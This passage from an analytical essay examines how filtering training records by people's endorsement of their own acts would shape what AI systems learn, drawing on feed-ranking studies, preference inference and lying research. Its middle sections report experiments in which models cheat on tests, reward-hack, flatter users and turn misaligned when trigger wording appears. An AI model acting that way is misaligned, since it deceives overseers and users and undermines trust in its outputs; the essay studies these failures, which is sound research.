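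Some evidence also suggests that people's approval of hostile posts conflicts with their own principles. Milli and colleagues cite a survey by Steve Rathje and co-authors in which American adults said that social media platforms amplify divisive content and should not. Many of the Twitter users presumably agreed, yet a third of the political posts in the feeds built from their approval attacked political opponents. The manager's approval of hiring her nephew conflicts with her principles in the same way. But nobody asked the same people both questions, so the users who approved of hostile posts may not be the ones who object to amplifying divisive content.

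The Indian results are harder to reconcile with this reading. Agan and colleagues describe discrimination and even violence between Hindus and Muslims as common in India. If approval preserves whatever prejudice a person's circle accepts, some religious bias should have appeared in what Indian users said they wanted to see, but their ratings showed little. This may be because participants were rating posts from people they knew, and someone with friends of another religion is probably less prejudiced than average, or has more tolerant friends. That would make the results consistent with the reading, but we can't tell from the study whether it is true.

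Two platforms and three kinds of group are too few to establish that acceptability explains the different results. The studies also used different measures, as Agan and colleagues recorded who had written a post, while Milli and colleagues recorded whom it attacked. The Facebook audit would have missed a user who welcomed posts from friends of every race but still enjoyed attacks on some racial group. A better test would use one platform and one measure, ask people how acceptable their friends find each prejudice, and check whether the most acceptable ones are the ones that survive ranking by approval.

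### A plain liking for agreeable views

The Twitter result has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve excuses. People like to read posts they agree with. A left-leaning reader who rejects right-leaning posts because she finds them wrong or dull will also reject any attacks on the left in those posts. She will keep left-leaning posts, including those that attack the right, even if she pays no attention to their tone.

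The survey's design makes this explanation hard to rule out. Participants rated a post's hostility towards the left only if they had judged the post right-leaning, and its hostility towards the right only if they had judged it left-leaning. Every recorded attack on a reader's own side therefore came from the other side, so disliking the attack and disliking the attacker's politics had the same effect on the feed. Comparing readers' responses to civil and hostile posts from the other side would help to separate these motives. If readers rejected both kinds of post equally often, hostility would not have affected their choices. Milli and colleagues suggest that readers might accept civil posts from their opponents, but note that the 18 or so posts available, about half of which came from an algorithm that favours anger, may have included few of these.

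Some of the hostility may also have been deserved. A post expressing frustration with a politician who took bribes would count as hostile, but a reader needs no excuse for wanting to see it. The 33% figure therefore doesn't measure how many wrongs got through the filter, and we can't tell from the study how many of those posts were unfair.

Participants judged posts written by others, while an endorsement filter would have people judge their own acts, which is the largest difference between the two. Someone who reads an unfair attack has less reason to look for an excuse than the person who wrote it, who has their own conduct to defend. Participants may also have wanted to see a post without approving of it. More than a third said they used Twitter mainly to stay informed, and someone might want to know about an ugly remark because it is ugly. A closer test would ask people whether they still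 stood by hostile posts they had written a month earlier.

Other features of the study limit how far its figures apply elsewhere. Milli and colleagues registered their comparison of the engagement and chronological feeds in advance, but the re-ranking was exploratory. About 77% of the participants leaned left, and they were younger than Twitter users in general. Judging about 18 posts in a row may have tired them, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed attention checks. GPT-4, a language model, labelled the same posts and gave similar results for the engagement feed, so the main results do not rest entirely on partisan readers' judgement of tone.

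### Users' values and X's feed

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values instead of about individual posts. Each participant completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. The researchers collected the participants' feeds in September and October 2024, used a language model to identify the values that each post expressed, and compared them with the participant's answers.

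People tended to follow accounts whose posts matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. X's algorithm then tended to promote the posts that matched less well (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues trace the mismatch to users' behaviour, particularly their replies. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07), perhaps because people reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X's algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence on individual behaviour is limited, because it comes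 from 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test.

This supports the case for filtering, but it also suggests that some kinds of raw behaviour are better evidence than others. People who repost something are telling their followers that it is worth reading, so a record of reposts already reflects some of the approval that an endorsement filter would select for.

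The study can't show which prejudices would survive such a filter, because Epstein and colleagues did not measure whom the posts attacked or rebuild the feeds from users' answers. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports that the team has since made a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values, and that Epstein warns it could do little more than echo personal tastes. Asking users about their values might not make them less tolerant of attacks on their opponents. A reader who ranks caring first, for example, may see a furious post about a heartless politician as an expression of that value.

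## What a learning system takes from the filtered record

The studies of Twitter, Facebook and X compared what people approved of with what they did, but the filter matters because a machine learns from what is left in the record. A record of the manager hiring her nephew could affect a system that imitates behaviour differently from one that infers aims. If the record also includes people's explanations, a system may learn their excuses as well as their acts.

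### Copying what remains

An imitator learns how often people choose each option in a given situation, so the relevant odds are those of a wrong against its good alternative. The filter multiplies these odds by the wrong's endorsement rate divided by the good act's, just as it does when comparing excused and unexcused wrongs. The table applies this to the 100 excused and 400 unexcused temptations behind the invented record, assuming that people who resisted endorse having done so 95% of the time, the same rate as for other good acts.

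| Temptation | Gave in, before filtering | Wrongs kept | Good acts kept | Gave in, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excused, such as favouring a relative | 80% | 68 | 19 | 78% |
| Unexcused, such as shouting at a clerk | 30% | 12 | 266 | 4% |

A perfect imitator in the manager's job would rarely shout, but it would favour a relative almost as often as the people it learned from. It would favour relatives more often than those people did only if they stood by favouritism more readily than fairness in the same situation, as did the managers who felt disloyal after turning a relative down.

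Real systems follow the frequencies in their data only roughly. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half of them in Spanish and half in French. On prompts of a different kind, the model then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. An error of that size would hide the change from 80% to 78%, but not the fall from 30% to 4%.

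### Why behaviour cannot separate aims from errors

A system that infers aims has to decide which acts express what a person wants and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. One part is a reward function R, and the other is a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. If π is the person's policy, then

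p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if the observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in every situation, the reward function R could still be anything, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. A machine that tries to serve the person without further assumptions therefore has no safe course of action. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

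The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be. Applied to the manager, these are:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, so she wanted to shout as well as to hire her nephew.
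- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always picks the option she likes least.

Any explanation of her behaviour has to contain enough information to generate it, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The absurd explanations add only a few instructions to that description. A sensible explanation, such as that she values fairness but has a blind spot about her family, is longer because it also has to specify how large the blind spot is and when it operates.

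Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't settle whether she likes or dislikes fairness. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner pursue the reverse of whatever it receives, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is hardly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results only for programming languages that can express such operations briefly. They conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, because an accurate account of human bias would need so much detail.

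People nevertheless interpret one another's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that people could not have learned these from observation alone. They think a few simple assumptions of this kind might be enough for a machine to interpret people's aims too.

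### What endorsement adds

An endorsement filter supplies an assumption of this kind, which is that acts people stand by express their aims and acts they disown are errors. If the manager answers sincerely, this rules out the explanation that she wants to do everything she does, because she disowns the shouting. It also counts against the explanation that she wants the opposite of what she does, because she stands by the hire.

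The assumption works well for the shouting but badly for the hire. Suppose a system starts with even odds that a wrong expresses one of the person's aims rather than a lapse from their principles. A person with the aim would do the act 90% of the time, and a person without it 30% of the time. Seeing the act once triples the odds of an aim, raising its probability from 50% to 75%.

The system then learns whether the person stands by the act. It assumes that people stand by 95% of the acts that express their aims but only 10% of their lapses. The manager disowns the shouting, so the odds that she aims to shout at clerks fall by a factor of 18 (0.90 / 0.05), and the probability drops to 14%. She stands by the hire, so the odds that she aims to favour relatives rise by a factor of 9.5, and the probability reaches 97%.

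The system is far too confident in the second conclusion if people can excuse this kind of lapse. If they stand by 85% of their excused lapses, the manager's yes should multiply the odds by only about 1.1 (0.95 / 0.85), which raises the probability to 77%, hardly more than it was before anyone asked her. These numbers are invented, but the mistake doesn't depend on them. The system has applied the endorsement rate for unexcused lapses to excused ones, and asking more managers with similar excuses would increase its confidence.

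Training on the filtered record alone can have a similar effect. The filter deletes the outbursts and binges that people regret, so the remaining choices look more consistent. A system that uses the Boltzmann model will therefore estimate a higher β, the reliability of people's choices, and be less likely to treat any remaining act as a slip.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue against using people's assessments of their own rationality as the missing assumption. These assessments vary between cultures, and people have blind spots about their own biases. Even the order of questions can change what people report about their values. An inference based on these answers therefore partly reflects the person's upbringing and how the questions were asked. In the manager's case, it also reflects which excuses her colleagues accept.

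### From one inferred aim to the next

A mistaken inference about one value can spread to others. de Font-Reaulx argues that a system should infer values from other values as well as from behaviour, because people want many things only as a means to something else. He gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu shot. A system that sees her do so might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. If it instead represents vaccination as a means of avoiding the flu, it can predict her attitude to things she has never had to choose. He writes the value of an outcome o as

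V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x_i)

Here r(o) is the value o has for its own sake, and Impact(o, x_i) is the difference the person expects o to make through a further outcome x_i.

The manager endorses "hiring the best fit", which she says is a means to a harmonious team. If the system accepts that explanation, it will favour her relatives only where it predicts they will get on with their colleagues. But if she hires relatives regardless of how they get on with colleagues, kinship predicts her choices better than harmony does. The system may then give kinship a large r(o) of its own and favour her relatives in promotions, contracts and references too. It would be treating her approval as evidence of an aim that she never stated and would probably deny.

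de Font-Reaulx leaves a related question open. Someone may value smoking only because they falsely believe that it is harmless, and he asks whether an AI should help them smoke or act on what they would want if they knew better. The manager's false belief is about her own motive, which is harder for an observer to check than the effects of tobacco.

Seeing how a person reached a decision might help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or to flatter him by letting him win. If she worked out the odds from the cards and called because she would probably win, she wants the money. If she called because Bob's confidence made her think she would probably lose, she wants him to win. The call is the same in both cases, so only her reasoning reveals her aim. The manager's explanation describes a comparison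 of applicants that did not determine the decision, so it only seems to provide this kind of evidence.

### Training on the excuse as well as the act

Language models learn from text in which people explain themselves, so their training record could easily contain the manager's reason next to her decision. A model might learn that hiring for fit is acceptable, and then use "fit" to justify choosing a tenant or a supplier. It might instead learn to distrust the excuse. With thousands of appointments to compare, it could detect that managers mention fit mostly when the applicant is a relative, although ordinary training wouldn't necessarily reward it for drawing any lesson from that.

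Several experiments have tested whether the reason attached to training data changes what a language model learns. None of them tested an endorsement filter. The experimenters wrote or generated the reasons themselves, and nobody asked the people whose conduct was in the data whether they endorsed it.

The best-known of these experiments, which Jan Betley and co-authors published in 2025, involved computer code with security flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes its three sets of training data. In the first, users asked for help with ordinary programming tasks and the assistant gave them insecure code without warning them that it was insecure. In the second, the assistant gave the same code, but users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. In the third, the assistant gave secure code.

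Models trained on the unexplained insecure code began to praise Nazis, tell lies and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Models trained on the other two sets did not show it. Betley and co-authors suggested that the educational request explained the insecure code without implying that the assistant was malicious.

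Other researchers have since reproduced the basic effect. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists versions that replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice or examples of cheating on tests, and versions that used reasoning models or models trained only to be helpful. It also reports Minder and co-authors' objection that training on such narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training.

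If the result carries over to human conduct, a model might infer from unexplained nepotism that the manager is unscrupulous, but from nepotism with an excuse that she is decent and cares about her team. In the second case, it might learn favouritism without learning dishonesty in general. The comparison is imperfect because a teacher's request really does make it acceptable to write insecure code, whereas the manager's reason is false and the model may have no way to tell.

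### Reasons that limit what a model learns

Tan and colleagues turned the idea into a technique in which they add an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when they test the model. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model tested without it used capitals but still answered in English.

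They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tests, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced the broader misbehaviour in all three cases. They got similar results with GPT-4.1-mini and with Qwen-2.5-32b, an open model.

The instruction need not excuse the behaviour. Calling an assistant evil is an accusation, yet it worked much like giving a teacher's legitimate purpose. A more specific instruction, that the assistant's code often contained subtle errors, also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that a relevant instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure for training to change the model's general character. On this account, "she wanted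 to help her nephew" might limit what a model learns from the hire as effectively as "he was the best fit".

The "evil" instruction limited the wider damage, but models trained with it still wrote insecure code when it was absent, perhaps because it described malice in general rather than the flaws in the code. A model that learned from the manager and her excuse might likewise treat people honestly in most matters but still favour relatives.

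### Excuses as triggers

Later tests found that the misbehaviour could return when part of a prompt resembled the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version of the insecure code and asked it eight general questions, 100 times each. Another language model rated almost none of the answers as misaligned. They then placed the same questions inside a request for class materials that mentioned "legitimate purposes". The misaligned share rose to 7.1% on average, although the request also stated that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. In one answer to a question about gender roles, the model said that women belong in the kitchen.

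Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either version. With GPT-4o, the educational wording produced only 0.3% misaligned answers, so the result varies a good deal between models.

A prompt can trigger the learned behaviour even when it contradicts the original instruction. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. Most of the models almost never called themselves Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did with the original one. They also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The wording of an excuse may therefore matter more than whether it applies. A model that had learned to associate "fit" with favouritism could respond to the word with favouritism, even in a policy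 that warns managers against hiring for fit.

Mixing in good examples didn't solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the general questions were misaligned. But when a prompt asked for the answer as Python code, the rate was 25.0% with the same mixture and 22.3% when insecure code made up only 20% of the data.

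This makes it harder to interpret the filter's reduction of wrongs from 20% of the record to 9.5%. A reduction of that size might make a model look much better in a general test but have little effect on how it behaves when someone offers a familiar excuse. An inspector would need to test the model on cases where someone favours a relative for a vacancy and cites "fit" as the reason.

Models trained on their own answers were sometimes less sensitive to triggers. In one test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately false answers to trivia questions, along with an instruction to answer such questions incorrectly. When the instruction appeared again, about 12% of the model's answers to the general questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, and about 22% if another model had written them. The advantage also appeared with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B.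 A model that learned from the record of human conduct would be training on text it didn't write.

### Good outcomes with bad reasoning

A filter that judges only acts may also let through reasoning that nobody would approve of. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by cheating, which meant writing code that gave a false answer for that case. When they told the model to pass every test, even by cheating, it cheated 28% of the time.

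The researchers then kept only honest solutions, removed the instruction to cheat, and trained the model on what remained. The final set had 146 examples, many of which they checked by hand. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than it had before. Another model, trained on honest solutions with the instruction left in place, cheated less.

The reasoning that came with the solutions is the likely explanation. In 32% of the examples, the model said that it intended to pass the tests, and in 20% it recognized that a test was wrong. In one case, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and the test listed 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a special case to satisfy the test, then wrote a correct program. Training on such examples rewarded thinking about cheating as well as deciding against it.

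The effect also depended on how often the model cheated before training. The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. Every model still cheated more than when it was trained with the instruction left in. The researchers tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They agreed with a commenter that training on the solutions without the reasoning would be a useful check.

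An endorsement filter could let through the same kind of example. Suppose the manager's notes show that she considered calling her nephew the better fit, then hired the outsider. She would stand by that decision, so the filter would keep it along with the notes. A model trained on many such notes might learn to look for ways to justify hiring a relative, even if every hiring decision in its data was fair.

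### Models that learn from users' approval

Companies also train assistants on how users rate their answers. If the manager asked an assistant whether she had been right to hire her nephew, she would probably rate an answer higher if it accepted her explanation. Training on such ratings could teach the assistant to supply excuses as well as repeat those in the record.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs or replace the user's own judgement about values and actions. In some, Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution, and in others it called people in their lives "toxic" or "narcissistic". Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

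In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher proportion of positive ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and helps to train assistants. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the riskier ones higher.

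These ratings compare conversations with each other, so they don't show whether Claude sides with users more often than a human adviser would. Many of the conversations also had nothing to do with excusing a wrong. The ratings record approval soon after an answer, before users have had much time to reflect. Some users sent messages Claude had written for them, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Asking these users again later would have caught the mistake, but it wouldn't work for the manager, who is still content with her decision a month after the hire.

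## How strong the effect is likely to be

What a system learns from the filtered record depends on how much the filter has changed that record, and the figures used so far to illustrate the change are all invented. Realistic figures would have to cover the share of wrongs, before filtering, that people can excuse, the difference in how often people endorse excused and unexcused wrongs, and the harm that each kind does. Psychologists and economists have studied parts of all three, but no published study seems to have taken a record of ordinary conduct, asked people which of their own acts they endorse, and calculated the rates.

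### Lies that people would tell again

The closest substitute is research on lying. In *Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues asked 77 students and 70 people from the local community to record every lie they told for a week, however small. Participants handed in their forms under numbers they chose, and could write "rather not say" instead of describing a lie. The students reported about two lies a day and the community members about one, so the students recorded roughly a thousand lies that week.

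According to *Serious Lies* (DePaulo, Ansfield and colleagues, 2004), people felt slightly more uncomfortable during and after telling an everyday lie than before it, but they had few regrets, and most said they would tell the lie again. If that counts as endorsing the lie, the endorsement rate for everyday lies is above one half.

This is a high rate for something most people teach their children not to do, but it doesn't measure the gap. About a quarter of the lies were meant to benefit somebody else, and many people would not call those wrong. The summary also doesn't give comparable rates for good acts, or for wrongs people find hard to excuse.

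For the later study, DePaulo and colleagues asked other students and community members about the most serious lie they had ever told or heard. They expected that most of these lies would hide bad behaviour, such as an affair, and that people would find them hard to justify unless the lies protected someone. The liars' distress varied with their reasons for lying. This fits the idea that people judge their wrongs by the available excuse, but someone may feel terrible about an act without disowning it, such as lying to a dying relative when they are sure it was right.

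*Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, 2014) covered a wider range of conduct and found that moral and immoral acts were surprisingly frequent. Its main results concern how such acts affected people's happiness and sense of purpose. Running a similar study and asking participants a month later whether they stood by each act would supply most of the missing numbers.

### People who make excuses and still feel guilty

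There is far more research on moral disengagement, Bandura's term for the ways people avoid condemning themselves. *Moral Disengagement Among Children and Youth* (Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel, 2014) pooled studies of aggression and found a correlation of 0.28, which means that moral disengagement accounts for about 8% of the variation in young people's aggression. *A meta‐analysis of the relationship between moral disengagement and bullying roles* (Killer, Bussey and colleagues, 2019) found a positive relationship with bullying across 47 samples and 43,809 young people. *Moral disengagement in youth* (Luo and Bussey, 2023) reviewed 157 studies with 118,501 participants and found a significant association with bad behaviour.

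It is well established that people with attitudes that excuse harm tend to do more of it. A child who agrees that some classmates deserve rough treatment is more likely to push them around. But that doesn't mean the child will endorse any particular shove, and an endorsement filter depends on judgments about particular acts.

Research on adults at work casts some doubt on whether well-excused vices will survive the filter. Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, found that people who readily disengage morally commit more misconduct at work, partly because they expect to feel less guilty about it. Afterwards, however, they tend to feel more guilt and shame than other people. This is some evidence against the objection's assumption that an excuse good enough to act on will also prevent later regret.

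These people may feel guiltier because they behave worse and so have more to feel guilty about, or because they stop believing the excuse. Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Do moral disengagers experience guilt following workplace misconduct?*, looked at what people do just after the misconduct. In three studies, including one that measured cheating objectively, people prone to disengagement again felt guiltier. In a fourth study, this was true only among people who made little or no attempt to excuse what they had just done. Among people who did excuse it, those prone to disengagement felt less guilty.

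So the rate of 0.85 used so far for excused wrongs may be too high. That rate fits the manager, who still believes a month later that her nephew was the best fit. If people went on believing their excuses in only two-thirds of cases, and endorsed 95% of those wrongs but 20% of the others, the rate for all excused wrongs would be 0.70. The rate probably also varies between workplaces. In Ogunfowora and colleagues' pooled results, moral disengagement is more common where supervisors are abusive or staff think office politics decides everything, and ethical leadership does relatively little to prevent it.

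### When most wrongs already have an excuse

Even a wide gap between the endorsement rates has little effect if nearly all the wrongs in the unfiltered record are excused. A record might have the usual 800 good acts and 200 wrongs, but with 180 of the wrongs excused and only 20 unexcused. At the original rates, the filter keeps 760 good acts, 2 unexcused wrongs and 153 excused ones. Wrongs fall from 20% of the record to about 17%, compared with 9.5% in the first record.

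The filter still raises the ratio of excused to unexcused wrongs by a factor of 8.5, but there were so few unexcused wrongs that a system trained on the filtered record would behave much like one trained on the original. The filter is designed to remove shouting, and these people seldom shout, so it would do little harm or good here.

The table applies other endorsement rates to both records. The rate for good acts is 0.95 in every set. In the low set, people disown half of their excused wrongs but defend a fair number of their unexcused ones when asked. The middle set uses 0.70 for excused wrongs and allows for people remembering some unexcused wrongs as better than they were. In the high set, people stand by excused wrongs as often as by good acts and disown almost all unexcused wrongs.

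| Endorsement rates | Unexcused wrongs | Excused wrongs | 40% of wrongs excused at first: all wrongs after filtering | Excused share of those wrongs | 90% of wrongs excused at first: all wrongs after filtering | Excused share of those wrongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.50 | 9.1% | 53% | 11.2% | 94% |
| Middle | 0.20 | 0.70 | 9.5% | 70% | 14.6% | 97% |
| Original example | 0.10 | 0.85 | 9.5% | 85% | 16.9% | 99% |
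| High | 0.05 | 0.95 | 9.7% | 93% | 18.5% | 99% |

In the first record, total wrongdoing falls by about half whichever rates apply, because a filter that lets through more nepotism also lets through less shouting. The rates affect the mix much more, and excused wrongs could make up anywhere from half to nearly all of the wrongs that remain. A designer who tracked only the total would not notice the difference.

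The total is the more informative figure in the second record. If the filter has barely reduced wrongdoing, either people stand by most of their wrongs or the designer has asked the wrong question. To use this test, the designer needs to identify wrongs without relying on the agents' answers, at least in a sample.

Excused wrongs rise as a share of the whole record only at the high rates, from 8.0% to 9.0% in the first record and from 18.0% to 18.3% in the second. At the low and middle rates, their share falls in both records.

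### How far excuses have already sorted the record

How close real records come to 90% depends partly on how much an excuse increases the chance that someone gives in to temptation. The best pooled evidence concerns people who avoid finding out what their choices do to others. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, reports that 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have obtained. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants received the information.

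If 30% of people acted selfishly when they knew the consequences, about 46% would do so when they could avoid knowing, so the excuse multiplies the rate by roughly 1.5. In the invented temptations behind the first record, the excuse multiplied the rate by about 2.7. People there had an excuse on one occasion in five, and 40% of the recorded wrongs were excused. With a factor of 1.5 and excuses just as common, only about 28% would be excused.

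A factor of that size could still produce the second record, but only if people already had an excuse on about six of every seven occasions when they were tempted. That is hard to believe of wrongdoing in general but less so of office work, where people can give a respectable-sounding reason for almost any decision about hiring, expenses or credit for a project.

The size of the effect also varies with the setting. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) covers 14 published studies that used the standard game, in which participants can click a button to learn how their choice affects someone else. The proportion who never clicked ranged from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%, the same as in the original experiment. Some studies found no effect, including one with Norwegian participants and some in which people were donating or had reason to trust each other.

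In an experiment that Zachary Grossman published in 2014, small changes to the screen had large effects. Far fewer participants stayed ignorant when they had to choose ignorance actively, and fewer still when the game showed the information by default. Grossman and Hua conclude that ignorance is a weaker excuse when people have to ask for it. Outside the laboratory, ignorance is usually the default. The manager, for example, would have to make an effort to learn how long the applicant she rejected stayed unemployed.

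But not everyone who stays ignorant is looking for an excuse. Grossman and Hua report that inattention and limited memory may explain a sizable part of the ignorance, so the 15.6 points probably include some selfish choices by people who weren't looking for one. A few participants avoided the information to commit themselves to being generous.

Studies of crime leave it unclear whether people usually find their excuses before they act. Sykes and Matza thought that delinquents neutralize a rule before they break it. In a 2005 review of five decades of research, Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes reported mixed support for this and argued that neutralization poorly explains why people start offending. They thought it could better explain why some people continue and others stop. An offender who has excused one theft feels less guilt about committing the next.

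Later studies conflict on whether excuses or delinquency come first. *Rationalizing Delinquency* (Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues, 2014) followed 626 young people in New Hampshire and found that behaviour changed attitudes much more than attitudes changed behaviour. *A causal model of neutralization acceptance and delinquency* (Topalli, Higgins and Copes, 2014) found that excuses and delinquency developed in parallel between the ages of 12 and 16, and concluded that the excuses had a causal effect. *Neutralization* (2021), a handbook chapter, still lists the question as unresolved.

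The order of excuse and act affects the two quantities in opposite ways. An excuse made before the act makes the act more likely, so it raises the share of excused wrongs in the original record and leaves less for the filter to remove. An excuse made after the act can't have led to it, but can still persuade the person to endorse it when asked, which widens the gap between endorsement rates.

### Dishonesty research that did not hold up

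Part of the research on cheating that popularised this picture of human nature has failed to replicate. In 2008 Nina Mazar and co-authors argued that people cheat as much as they can without thinking of themselves as dishonest, which is close to the psychology behind the objection. In one of their experiments, participants cheated less on a set of puzzles after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. When 25 laboratories repeated the experiment ten years later, the reminder did not reduce cheating.

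A second well-known result, from 2012, was that people report more honestly if they sign a form before filling it in rather than after. The original team and two colleagues failed to reproduce it in six further studies. The journal retracted the paper in 2021, after other researchers showed that its field experiment on car mileage used fabricated data.

Shaul Shalvi and co-authors reported in 2012 that people who rolled a die in private and were paid for high numbers lied more when they had to answer quickly. They also reported that giving people time made them honest if they had no justification for lying. Two direct replications of the experiment without justifications, published in 2020, did not find the effect of time pressure. This matters for an endorsement filter because it weakens one reason to think that the raw record of behaviour mixes wrongs done in haste with the honesty people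 show when they have time to think.

Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies in 2019 and found that participants gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. But this average doesn't show that people lie only as far as they can excuse it. Many may dislike lying or want to seem honest, and Abeler and his co-authors found that a combination of these two motives explained the data best.

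Pooled results show that the evidence on chosen ignorance has held up much better than the failed studies, which mostly tested whether a simple reminder or a little more time makes people honest. Their failure doesn't help measure the gap between endorsement rates, but it should reduce confidence in any precise theory of how people protect their self-image.

### Limits on what people can excuse

The effect may be weaker than the original example suggests. Ziva Kunda argued in "The Case for Motivated Reasoning" (1990) that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together reasons that seem good enough to convince an impartial observer. The manager can think of her nephew as the best fit because he is a plausible candidate. If he had failed the qualifying exam and insulted the interviewers, she would have found this much harder to believe.

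If Kunda is right, excused wrongs should mostly be close calls, so those that pass the filter should tend to be mild. A manager who favours her nephew over a slightly better applicant has an easy excuse, which she would lack if the other applicant were far better and the damage greater. This is consistent with DePaulo and colleagues' work on lying, in which people would mostly tell their everyday lies again, while the researchers expected serious lies to be harder to justify.

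Kunda's limit is only as strict as the observer people have in mind. A manager whose colleagues all hire relatives needs only a weak excuse to convince them, and she may never consider what a stranger would think. In an ordinary endorsement survey, she also doesn't have to defend her answer to anyone, so her excuse only has to hold up to her own questioning.

Jon Elster, a political theorist, described how having to give acceptable reasons can restrain even insincere people. He noticed that in debates over constitutions, delegates who want to protect their own interests have to argue in terms of the common good. He called the result "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". A speaker who has appealed to a principle will look like an opportunist if he drops it as soon as it works against him. He will also look suspicious if the principle matches his interests too closely, so he may have to settle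 for less than he wanted.

The manager's excuse could similarly constrain her. Having told everyone that she hires for fit, she may have to turn down the next relative who applies if the team dislikes them. Her conduct would then be a little better than simple favouritism. Most of this improvement would already be in the record before filtering, as fewer or milder excused wrongs. It wouldn't narrow the gap in endorsement rates, since she would be just as willing to stand by the hires she did manage to justify.

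Kunda and Elster therefore give reasons to expect excused wrongs to do less harm, but no reason to expect people to disown them. Their work and the evidence that guilt often returns make the middle rates in the table more believable than the high ones for everyday misconduct. At those rates, the filter raises the share of wrongs that are excused from 40% to 70% in the first record, while making excused wrongs less common overall.

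### Harms that come with a justification

That judgement could be wrong about the worst things people do. Kunda's argument suggests that a person acting alone would struggle to excuse a serious crime, but organizations did much of the greatest harm in history, and they supply their members with justifications.

Roy Baumeister, a psychologist, argued in *Evil* (1997) that people who do terrible things rarely think of themselves as evil. Some want money, or revenge for an insult, but others believe they are serving a high ideal and so have a duty to continue. Alan Fiske and Tage Rai went further in *Virtuous Violence* (2014), arguing that most violence is morally motivated, meaning that the people who commit it think they ought to. Their examples include honour killings, torture and war.

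One can doubt how far this extends. Someone who says they killed for a cause has good reason to say so even if it isn't true, and a book that collects such cases can't show how common they are among all acts of violence. But an endorsement filter would keep the killing whether or not the killer was sincere.

Large commercial harms seem to involve excuses too. *The suspension of morality in organisations* (Fida, 2024) cites settlements worth $26 billion over the American opioid epidemic and a $90 million settlement over Facebook's tracking of logged-out users. In these cases, members of an organization together served its goals at the expense of customers. Fida treats this as a collective form of moral disengagement, which studies of individuals can miss.

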